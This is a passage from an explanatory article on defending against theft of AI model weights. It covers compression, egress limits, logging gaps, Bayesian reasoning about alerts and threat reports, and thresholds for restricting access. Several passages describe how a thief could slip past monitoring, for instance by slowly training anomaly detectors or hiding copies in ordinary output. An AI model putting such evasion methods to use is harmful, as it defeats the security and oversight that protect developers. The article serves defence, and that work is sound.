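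The compression results also complicate another of their assumptions, that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. If that is true, stopping a transfer at 90 percent is still a success, and a late restriction is much better than none. But the defender may not know how much of the model has left. Suppose the logs show that 260 gigabytes have left. That is 7 percent of a 3.6-terabyte file, but it could also be a complete copy compressed 14-fold. The security team shouldn't assume that it has time left just because the amount transferred is much smaller than the original file.

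Some valuable files are too small to be protected by their size, as frontier weights might be. Companies often customise an openly available model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. According to Rinberg's post, a typical adapter is 10 to 200 megabytes, and a thief could copy one out in an estimated 20 minutes to eight hours, hidden within the normal traffic of a small team.

### Is the chance of detection really constant?

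No developer has published a measured value of p for weight theft. As a rough comparison, Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that intruders in its 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A constant daily chance of detection of about 4.8 percent would produce that median, whereas a p of 0.1 percent would produce a median of nearly two years. At 4.8 percent, a 188-day theft would almost never finish undetected, but a 3.7-day theft would succeed 83 percent of the time.

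That rate is probably too optimistic for a quiet thief. Investigators can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, and some criminals reveal themselves quickly because they want immediate disruption. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who stay hidden much longer. RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, which makes 0.1 percent look plausible for a state.

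The chance of detection probably also depends on how fast the thief works, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is missing from their model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that faster leaks were generally easier to detect and that some slow ones went undetected. Doubling the speed would halve T, so if it also exactly doubled p, the thief's chance of success would be about the same at any speed. If p rose more steeply than that, a slower thief would be more likely to succeed.

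A defender may also be wrong about whether its monitoring can detect the theft. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 1 percent and an even chance that it is zero, because the thief has found a route that nobody watches. A 188-day theft then has about a 58 percent chance of success, which is the average of 15 percent if p is 1 percent and 100 percent if p is zero. Putting the average p of 0.5 percent into the formula would give only 39 percent. Months without an alert are weaker reassurance than the formula suggests, because a company whose monitoring had a blind spot would also see no alerts.

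Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose looking for such a theft by having a trusted server re-run a random sample of requests and compare the results with what customers received. They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. From the result for one 30-billion-weight model, they estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model without triggering the check would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. However, they assume the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could shrink the file 14-fold, 200 days would become about two weeks.

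### What does halving an egress limit do?

An egress limit sets a minimum time for any theft over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The minimum time is the size of the stolen copy divided by the limit, so halving the limit doubles it.

With a limit of 1 terabyte a day, our 3.6-terabyte file would take at least 3.6 days to leave. Halving the limit raises that to 7.2 days. For a copy compressed 14-fold, halving the limit raises the minimum from about 6 hours to about 12. The extra 6 hours could matter a great deal to a company whose security team needs a night to work out what is happening.

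Halving the limit helps less the longer the defender waits. If 2 terabytes have left after two days, the remaining 1.6 terabytes would take 1.6 days to leave at the old limit and 3.2 days at the new one. The defender gains 1.6 days, compared with 3.6 days if it had halved the limit at the start.

The limit can't go below what customers need, though. Rinberg's post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit set to match demand would guarantee only about a day before the weights could be gone. The comment that cites Grok-4's size puts both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre, which makes the guaranteed time a few hours to ten days. Another reader objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would block all answers to customers, and that somebody would surely notice 24 hours of failed requests. Rinberg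 agreed. The one-day figure is a worst case, in which the thief doesn't care about being noticed or the defender can't respond.

Companies can lower the limit on outgoing data without cutting customers off by compressing the model's answers before sending them. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed ordinary chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any of it. That would allow a limit about ten times lower, so a theft that would have taken one day would take about ten. A thief can compress the weights too, so the actual gain depends on how much each side can compress its data.

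Halving the overall limit may do nothing against a patient thief. The text-only thief takes 0.6 gigabytes of the roughly 3 terabytes sent each day to all 100 million users, so the theft would still fit easily under the lower limit. Halving each account's output limit would work better. It would double the time needed for the compressed theft to 375 days and cut the thief's chance of success from 83 to 69 percent if p is 0.1 percent, or from 15 to about 2 percent if p is 1 percent. But honest customers would also get half as much output.

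### Copies that never cross the network

An insider who carries the weights out on a storage device is not constrained by the number of accounts, the usable share of output or the egress limit. The defender has only as long as the insider needs to copy the file and walk out. A pocket-sized drive can hold 3.6 terabytes, and the network logs will not show it leaving the building. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their model, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues exclude stolen hardware from theirs.

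Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for egress limits published in February 2024, acknowledges this gap. It gives about a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat a data centre's physical security, for example by taking the weights out on a thumb drive. Against this, it suggests searching everyone who leaves and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. A company that suspects an insider should therefore not be reassured by an estimate, based on network traffic, that the weights would take a long time to leave.

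A forensic watermark, a signature hidden in the weights, may help after a theft because it stays with the file whether the thief sends it over a network or carries it out. Brown and colleagues wrote a 128-bit message into one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was made. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, so a company could quickly give each server's copy its own mark. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might, and still recovered the message without errors.

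That was a fairly gentle test. The researchers used about 800 times as many tokens to repair the compressed 1.5-billion-weight model, and they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The company also needs the stolen file to read the mark, and a state that runs the model in private has no reason to release it. But if a copy surfaces, investigators can use the message to identify which machine it came from and which days' logs to examine.

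## What do logs and threat reports show?

Tracing a stolen copy to a particular day helps only if the company recorded what happened that day and still has the records. Logs, the files in which machines automatically record what happens on them, are also the main evidence while a theft may be in progress. Four kinds of log matter most when somebody may be copying weights.

| Log | What it records | A theft it can miss |
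|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, time, device, method of login | A thief using an employee's stolen session |
| File reads | Which account or program opened a file, and how much it read | Someone copying the whole disk from outside the operating system |
| Network traffic | Sending machine, destination, number of bytes | A copy hidden in ordinary answers or carried out on a drive |
| Approvals | Who asked for access, who agreed, the stated reason | Two employees working together, or an approved job that a thief has altered |

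In the hypothetical case at two in the morning, the file-read log shows that the account has read far more data than usual. This is weak evidence of theft, because a serving machine reads the whole weight file every time it starts. The engineer on duty can check the other logs. The reading is probably harmless if somebody approved a deployment that night and no unusual amount of data was sent out. If there was no approval and 260 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address, the engineer has much more reason to worry.

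### Gaps in the logs

Some machines keep no useful logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who hide on routers and similar devices because these can't run ordinary detection software. Other intruders take over the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and have used it to copy entire virtual disks without logging in to the systems that used them. If one of those disks held weights, the file-read log inside the virtual computer would show nothing unusual.

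Log entries from a stolen session look normal. A thief can copy the token that keeps an employee logged in and use the account without the password or hardware key. Mandiant notes that these tokens often keep working after the employee logs out. The log shows the employee's name, and only details such as an odd hour or an unfamiliar network address suggest that someone else was using the account.

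Intruders also delete evidence. Some groups in Mandiant's cases cleared system logs and disguised changes to files, which made it nearly impossible to work out when they had taken data. The usual defence is to send every log entry to a separate central system as soon as a machine writes it, so that wiping the machine later destroys little evidence. The central system can also raise an alert when a machine stops sending entries. This can happen for innocent reasons, such as a crash, so the security team still has to find out why.

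Companies discard many logs themselves, often after 90 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that lets attackers return to a system, lasted an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases. A company that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers such an intrusion after 393 has lost the records of roughly the first 300 days, including the break-in. Short retention could also mislead an AI company about how much it has lost. If the company discovered the compressed 188-day theft described earlier only on its last day, 90 days of traffic logs would cover slightly less than half of the transfer, and the security team might conclude that half of the weights were still safe. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year.

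A patient intruder may be able to avoid detection without deleting any logs. Detection software either looks for patterns from known attacks or flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular account. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out that the first method is poor at detecting new attacks, and that an attacker can gradually train the second to treat illegitimate activity as normal. For example, a thief could make an account read a few percent more data each week until reading terabytes looked routine.

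### What is one alert worth?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much an alert should change the defender's belief, meaning the probability that a theft is under way. It needs a starting belief, called the prior, and two facts about the alert. The detection rate is how often the alert fires when a theft is under way, and the false alarm rate is how often it fires when there is none. The rule is

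belief after an alert = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

As an illustration, suppose that on an ordinary day the prior is 0.1 percent, the detection rate is 90 percent and the false alarm rate is 1 percent. Then the belief after one alert is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083, or 8.3 percent

Over 100,000 such days, a theft would be under way on 100, and the alert would fire on 90 of those. It would also fire 999 times on the other 99,900 days, so only 90 of the 1,089 alerts would be real. An alert therefore raises the defender's estimated probability of theft about 80-fold, but a false alarm is still much more likely.

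Suppose another company sends a threat report warning that someone is offering the model for sale. To use the report, the defender needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if a theft is under way than if none is. Perhaps such a report would arrive in 10 percent of real cases and 2 percent of false alarms, for a ratio of 5. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of a theft divided by the probability of no theft. If the defender put the probability of a theft at 8.3 percent before the report, the odds were 0.09. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.45, which convert back to a probability of 0.45 / 1.45, or 31 percent.

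That step is valid only if the report is based on separate evidence. Suppose the developer had sent the suspicious address to a government agency in the morning, the agency had circulated it, and the other company had passed it back as a warning. The warning would have arrived whether or not a theft was under way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 8.3 percent. Treating the warning as independent evidence would mistakenly raise the belief to nearly four times that level.

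Often the developer won't know where a report came from. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of receiving a report that only repeats the alert, whether or not there is a theft. The likelihood ratio is then roughly (10 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 3, and the developer's belief that there is a theft rises to 21 percent. Calling the sender to ask what they saw, and when, may be enough to establish whether the report only repeats the alert.

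The results depend heavily on the assumed values, as the next table shows. The last column gives the results assuming an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Prior | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Belief after one alert | Belief after the alert and the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 47% | 82% |
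| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 4.3% |

Cutting the false alarm rate by 90 percent raises the probability that an alert indicates a real theft from 8.3 to 47 percent, while catching every theft barely changes it. The prior probability of theft matters just as much and is the hardest number to justify, because nobody has a reliable count of past thefts. Two companies with identical alerts could reasonably reach very different estimates if a foreign government badly wants one company's model. How high the probability must be to justify restricting access is a separate question, which also depends on the restriction's downsides.

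### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The low 8.3 percent figure is an example of a general problem Axelsson described in computer security. When intrusions are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Overlooking this rarity is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen users that writes a million log entries a day. Grouping them in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the detection software catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000, the two real alarms come with about 100 false ones, so only 2 percent are real. Missing some intrusions lowers the share of real alarms much less. At the lower false alarm rate, if the software catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of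 its alarms are still real.

People stop responding well before 98 percent of alarms are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm if half its warnings were false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

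Serious attempts on weights are presumably much rarer than the two intrusions a day in Axelsson's imagined network, which would make a larger share of alerts false. But Axelsson assumed that each intrusion affects only one event, while someone copying terabytes may set off several different alerts. Two independent alerts, each with the rates in the first row of the table, would raise the belief from 0.1 percent to 89 percent. If the same unannounced deployment triggered both, however, the second would barely change the belief.

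Mandiant recommends that companies treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because criminals who break in now often pass their access straight to a more dangerous group. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Axelsson's arithmetic shows that most such alerts will be false, but a company can investigate an alert quickly without shutting anything down. Mandiant also advises security teams to look for combinations of events instead of judging each alert alone, which is a practical way to reduce false alarms. Erbacher et al. (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false alarms as closely as real ones. At an AI company, that could mean finding out which backup or deployment job keeps triggering an alert and getting its owners to announce it beforehand.

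### Why a quiet log may mean little

Bayes' rule also applies when no alert fires. The likelihood ratio is then the chance that the detector misses a theft, divided by the chance that it raises no alert when there is no theft. For the detector in the example, that is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so a day without an alert lowers the estimated probability of theft from 0.1 percent to about 0.01 percent. If the detector caught only 5 percent of thefts, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, and the estimate would barely change.

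The difference matters more when suspicion is high. Suppose the alert and the independent report have raised the estimated probability of theft to 31 percent, and the security team then searches a second set of logs and finds nothing. If that search would reveal 90 percent of thefts, the probability falls to about 4 percent. If it would reveal half of them, the probability falls only to 19 percent, and if it would reveal 5 percent, it falls to 30 percent. Engineers who report that "the logs are clean" therefore leave out the most important fact, which is how likely those logs were to show this kind of theft.

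Axelsson calculated that, in the imagined network, the absence of an alarm almost always means that there is no intrusion, but only because intrusions are so rare. Since 99.998 percent of events are harmless, a detector that never caught anything would give nearly the same reassurance. That reassurance is worthless to a company that already has good reason to suspect a theft.

A company can estimate its detection rate by staging harmless thefts. A test team copies a dummy file as large as the model weights, and the company counts how often its monitoring detects the copying. Mandiant recommends realistic exercises of this sort, as well as regular checks that important machines are producing the expected logs. The measured rate applies only to the methods the team tried. Catching nine out of ten fast transfers is no evidence that monitoring would catch a thief who smuggles the weights out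 in chat responses over six months.

### What makes a threat report useful

Threat reports can reveal what a company's own logs missed, and specific reports are the most useful. If a report names an account, a server address and a time, engineers can check it against the logs within minutes. A general warning that foreign hackers are interested in AI companies gives engineers nothing to check. It also has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the sender would probably have issued it whether or not anyone was stealing this developer's weights.

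A report is also less useful when it arrives late. A company that learns an intruder was active last night may be able to stop a transfer, but if it finds out six months later, the report mainly helps it work out what it lost, provided it still has the logs.

Government warnings are particularly likely to arrive late or with details missing. An intelligence agency may have learned of a theft from an intercepted message or an informant. If it tells the developer which account the thief is using and the developer closes that account, the thief may guess how the agency found out. Officials may therefore remove the most useful details or wait for permission to share them. They may also brief only employees with a security clearance, who can't tell the engineers what to look for. A vague warning may be based on strong evidence, but the developer can't tell whether it is.

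In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign organisations of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training another model on their answers. It wrote that the government "has information indicating" such campaigns by entities "principally based in China", according to PC Gamer, which was relaying a Financial Times report. The White House also promised to share information with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling American models earlier that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

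The second document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is much more specific. It is a joint advisory published in September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests. For most of these companies, the advisory lists the American models they allegedly used and the skills they allegedly copied. But it traces the campaigns back to at least late 2024, so some of this information reached the public almost two years after the events.

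Specific details can still be wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The error may be only in the dates, but a developer that relied on them would search the wrong part of its logs.

The agencies state as fact that the companies carried out the campaigns, and use "likely" only for the claim that the Chinese government knew. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. A developer that receives a private warning with a word like "likely" in it shouldn't simply adopt 60 or 70 percent as its own estimate, because the agency's estimate already includes the agency's own prior and possibly evidence that the developer supplied. The developer needs to know what new evidence the agency has and how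 often similar evidence has led to false alarms.

A government in a trade dispute, a rival developer or a security company looking for customers may also have its own reasons to publish a warning. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A warning can be true even if its sender has a motive, but its likelihood ratio is lower if the sender would readily issue it on weak evidence.

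### What the September advisory implies about weights

The advisory is good evidence of intent. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and the companies apparently went to considerable trouble to continue it. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from. Companies that want a model's abilities this much might also want its weights.

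Distillation is weak evidence that a company can reach a model's weights, because it needs only a customer's access. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the warning signs of distillation, which include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. A developer could find many such accounts and still have no reason to think that an intruder was inside its network. Successful distillation might even make theft less tempting, because a company that can copy enough of a model's abilities through its API has less need to risk stealing the weights.

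A developer might therefore raise its prior slightly. If the advisory justified an increase of a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, one alert would raise the developer's estimate to 9.8 percent instead of 8.3. The developer should make that adjustment only once, no matter how many newspapers repeat the story. Some of the agencies' evidence may also have come from the American companies, in which case the advisory contains less new information for them than for others.

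Google's Threat Intelligence Group published more direct evidence on the same day, 8 September. It warned that hackers increasingly target AI companies' assets, including model weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a Chinese state-backed group targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Extortion gangs had stolen models, source code and research and threatened to publish them. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese news report, describes one case in which intruders took proprietary AI models and drug research from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. These victims probably had weaker defences and smaller models than a frontier developer. Still, the intruders took the models themselves, so these cases are a better reason to raise the prior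 than any amount of distillation.

### How intrusions come to light

Companies often learn of a break-in from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34 percent of cases, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 percent. Criminals who want a ransom have to make contact eventually, but a frontier developer can't expect a state to do the same.

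Warnings from outsiders also tend to come later than internal detection. Mandiant found that the median intrusion lasted 25 days when an outsider alerted the victim and nine days when the victim noticed first, according to a summary on longform.social. Outsiders may be hearing about the well-hidden intrusions that the victim's own monitoring missed, so the gap doesn't prove that they are slow.

Mandiant found that espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a 122-day median would correspond to about 0.57 percent a day, and the compressed 188-day theft would finish undetected about 34 percent of the time. That percentage would be higher if undiscovered espionage lasts longer than the discovered cases.

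More detail is available about three intrusions at leading AI companies, none of which is known to have reached weights. In 2023, an intruder gained access to OpenAI's internal messages. Reuters' sources said that the intruder took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express, while OpenAI said that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both statements can be true, because employees may discuss a model's design in such channels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the intrusion.

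Hacktron AI's break-in at OpenAI began on 23 July 2026, when its researchers found a flaw in how the company's public discussion forum processed images. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had a working version. The attack gave the researchers access to the forum's server and users' login tokens. Some tokens belonged to OpenAI employees and, to the researchers' surprise, also worked on ChatGPT.

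*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), Hacktron's own account, reports that the researchers used an employee's coding assistant to propose a small change to a document. They wanted to prove that they had reached OpenAI's code repository while avoiding anything sensitive. The account gives the proposal's number as 1,186,742. GitHub, which hosts the code, numbers proposals and other items in a single sequence, so more than a million of these had come before it. One more proposal from a real employee's account would be easy to overlook.

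After the researchers contacted it, OpenAI cancelled the affected tokens and sessions and reduced what forum tokens could do. It said its review of the GitHub logs found "limited reads" of private information about the code and its changes. The logs were evidently good enough to reconstruct what the intruders did. OpenAI did not mention an alert before the researchers' contact in its published reply, so the case is little help in estimating how often its monitoring would detect a thief who did not contact the company.

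Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former US government staff, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software under a programme that rewards people for finding flaws. It then turned to business software made by other companies, and its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It also said the intruders had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

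The word "some" suggests a detection rate above zero, but one case can't show whether monitoring caught the intrusion early or only after the agents had read most of what they were looking for. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, its own logs presumably contained activity that Cathedral's report left out, and a developer that relied on the report alone would have underestimated the intrusion.

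Inc. Russia reports that three federal departments had recently hired Cathedral for security work, so the company has a commercial interest in the story. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Anthropic disconnected the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. When an intruder breaks in through a supplier's software, some of the most useful logs may be on the supplier's machines, and the developer has to ask for them while the intruder may still be inside.

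## How much suspicion justifies each restriction?

In the earlier example, one alert and an independent threat report raised the defender's belief in a theft to 31 percent. Whether that is enough to stop research depends on how valuable the weights are and how disruptive each restriction would be. Incident responders have little guidance on this. Spring and Illari (2019) examined the practical advice in *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis* and found a significant gap in how it treats decisions and the weighing of evidence. Weather forecasters, doctors and statisticians have studied similar decisions for decades, and a developer can adapt their rules. The calculations below assume that the thief does not react to the defender.

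### The basic rule

A restriction is worth imposing when the loss it should prevent, on average, is larger than its cost:

belief × share of theft risk removed × loss > cost

The loss is the total harm if the weights are stolen. The share of risk removed is how far the restriction lowers the chance that a theft already under way will succeed. Rearranging the rule gives the threshold, the belief at which the restriction becomes worth its cost:

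threshold = cost / (share of theft risk removed × loss)

If a restriction removed all the risk, the threshold would be its cost divided by the loss from a theft. Forecasters use this simpler version. According to *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), if the forecast probabilities are accurate, crews should treat a road once the probability of ice reaches the cost of treatment divided by the loss from leaving an icy road untreated. If treatment costs 1,000 and an untreated icy road costs 20,000, the threshold is 5 percent.

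An early version of this rule for computer security leaves out the probability that the attack is real. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, recommends responding to a detected attack only if the damage it could do is at least as large as the cost of responding. On the paper's scale, an outsider who gains full control of a machine does 100 points of damage and responding costs 60, so the company should respond. A quick scan for weak points does 2 points of damage and responding costs 5, so the company should only log it. The rule uses the worst possible damage because an attack in progress may not have done its harm yet. But if only 8.3 percent of full-control alarms are real, the average damage per alarm is 8.3 points, which doesn't justify a response costing 60.

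### Three thresholds

Suppose that losing the weights would do 10,000 units of damage, and that a theft would finish within a day unless stopped. Each restriction stage lasts a day and adds to the stages below it.

| Restriction stage | Added cost | Further risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tighter checks | 10 | 40 percentage points | 10 / (0.40 × 10,000) = 0.25% |
| 2: narrowed access | 200 | 30 percentage points | 200 / (0.30 × 10,000) = 6.7% |
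| 3: isolation | 2,000 | 25 percentage points | 2,000 / (0.25 × 10,000) = 80% |

After one alert, the probability of theft is 8.3 percent, which justifies stages 1 and 2. The report raises it to 31 percent, which still justifies only those two stages. Suppose the team then finds that 260 gigabytes went to an address that no known job uses, and suppose such a transfer is 20 times more probable if there is a theft than if there isn't. The odds of theft rise from 0.45 to 9, a probability of 90 percent, and stage 3 becomes worthwhile.

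The threshold for isolation is high because the cheaper stages have already removed 70 points of the risk, and isolation removes only 25 more. A company that compares isolation with doing nothing, rather than with stage 2, would set the threshold too low, at 23 percent, because all three stages together cost 2,210 units and remove 95 points. At a belief of 31 percent, the expected total cost, including the remaining risk of theft, is 1,140 units for stage 2 and 2,365 for stage 3.

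If the weights are worth ten times as much, every threshold falls tenfold, to 0.025, 0.67 and 8 percent. On an ordinary day, before checking that day's logs, the company already believes there is a 0.1 percent chance of a theft, so stage 1 becomes permanent. The first alert raises that to 8.3 percent, just above the threshold for stage 3. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent a day, the company would isolate its weights three or four times a year when no theft is under way. Those shutdowns are still justified given what the company knows at the time, but it would gain a lot from fixing its false alarms beforehand.

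The thresholds also depend on the kind of theft. If copying the weights over an open link takes 48 minutes, stage 2 removes no risk because it takes about an hour to switch on. Isolation then has to be compared with stage 1. If stage 1 still removes 40 points, isolation removes another 55 for an extra 2,200 units, so its threshold falls from 80 to 40 percent.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found a similar pattern in a detector modelled on one from a 1998 US military test. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion is 500 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. On that assumption, the operator should ignore the alarms when fewer than about 7 in 100 million attempts to use the system are intrusions. When more than 0.71 percent are intrusions, the operator should treat every attempt as an intrusion, even if there is no alarm. Alarms affect the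 decision only between those two rates. The test had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, or about 0.007 percent, which is well inside that range.

### When is it worth waiting?

So far the defender has made one choice using the evidence it already has, but it could often learn more first. At a 90 percent probability of theft, with stage 2 already on, the rule favours isolation. But suppose the team could spend an hour on another check, such as waking the engineer whose account read the weights, and that this check is right 90 percent of the time whether or not there is a theft.

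Isolating at once has an expected cost of 2,450 units, made up of 2,000 for the isolation itself and 450 for thefts that succeed anyway. If the team checks first, there is an 82 percent chance that the result points to theft and the company isolates. Otherwise, the estimated probability of theft falls to 50 percent, and the company stays at stage 2 and saves the 2,000 units. Checking first has an expected cost of 2,315 units, which is 135 less than isolating at once, provided the theft can't finish during the check.

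Each percentage point of probability that a real theft would finish during that hour lowers the value of waiting by about 20 units. Above about 7 percent, the company should isolate immediately. An egress limit can give the defender time to check first. At 1 terabyte a day, a full-size copy of the weights takes 3.6 days to leave. A defender who doesn't know how much has already left might put the chance of the theft finishing in the next hour at about 1 percent, so the check is worthwhile. A copy compressed 14-fold takes only about six hours, which raises the chance to roughly one in six, so the company shouldn't wait. If the theft takes 48 minutes, the weights are gone before the check is complete.

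*Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) summarises a related result from economics, that waiting before an irreversible decision has value when the outcome is uncertain. Its own model shows that this value falls when the incoming information is noisier, because the decision-maker learns more slowly. In a suspected theft, lost research time and the loss of the weights are both irreversible, so the result gives the company reasons both to wait and to restrict access immediately.

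A check also has no value if its result couldn't change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used this idea to derive two thresholds for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test first if it is in between. For the one-hour check and the decision about stage 3, the thresholds are about 31 and 97 percent if waiting carries no risk. If the belief in a theft starts below 31 percent, even a result pointing to theft would leave it under 80 percent, and if it starts above 97 percent, even a reassuring result would leave it over 80. Any risk that the theft finishes during the check narrows the range between the thresholds.

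Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, measured how often investigating before acting was the best choice in a simulated chemical plant. A group of sensors keeps sending the same readings because either a network link has failed or a piece of equipment has frozen. Tracing the link takes two minutes, while the wrong repair wastes most of an hour as the plant drifts towards an emergency shutdown. Investigating first was best in 15.5 percent of ambiguous decisions under ordinary conditions. In a set of harder cases, it was best in 33.1 percent of the ambiguous decisions where no backup channel was available.

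In a simulation, Ruzbahani scored decisions using the true cause, and investigating first was the best choice only 1.1 to 1.3 percent of the time. This is because someone who already knows the cause gains little from investigating. A company that reviews old incidents this way could wrongly conclude that its engineers waste time on checks. The simulation covers accidental faults, though, and a thief can forge or delete the evidence a check relies on.

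More evidence may also not arrive in time. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), whose examples include the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems, notes that this is true of many urgent decisions. The defender then has to apply the basic rule to its current belief.

### Shiryaev's rule

Monitoring systems keep producing new readings, and after each one the defender has to decide again whether to act. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. It is part of optimal stopping, the mathematics of choosing when to act while information is still arriving. The pattern of readings changes at some unknown moment, and the aim is to notice the change quickly without too many false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists detecting computer intrusions among the method's applications.

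The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the version in which the change has the same small chance, ρ, of starting before each reading. The defender updates its belief p in two steps. It first allows for the chance that a theft has just begun:

q = p + (1 − p) × ρ

It then applies Bayes' rule, using the likelihood ratio L of the new reading:

new p = (q × L) / (q × L + 1 − q)

The defender acts as soon as p reaches a fixed threshold. If the readings are independent and the defender knows both patterns, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

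The table shows an invented run with one reading a day and ρ = 0.1 percent. The theft begins on day 4. The last column is for CUSUM, a second method explained below.

| Day | Likelihood ratio of the reading | Belief | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20% | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.08% | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.09% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.75% | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7% | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 12.6% | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 36.8% | 8 |
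| 8 | 8 | 82.4% | 11 |

With the thresholds from the original example, the company would move to stage 1 on day 4, stage 2 on day 6 and stage 3 on day 8. Five mildly suspicious days in a row justify isolation, even though no single reading is strong evidence (the largest likelihood ratio is 8).

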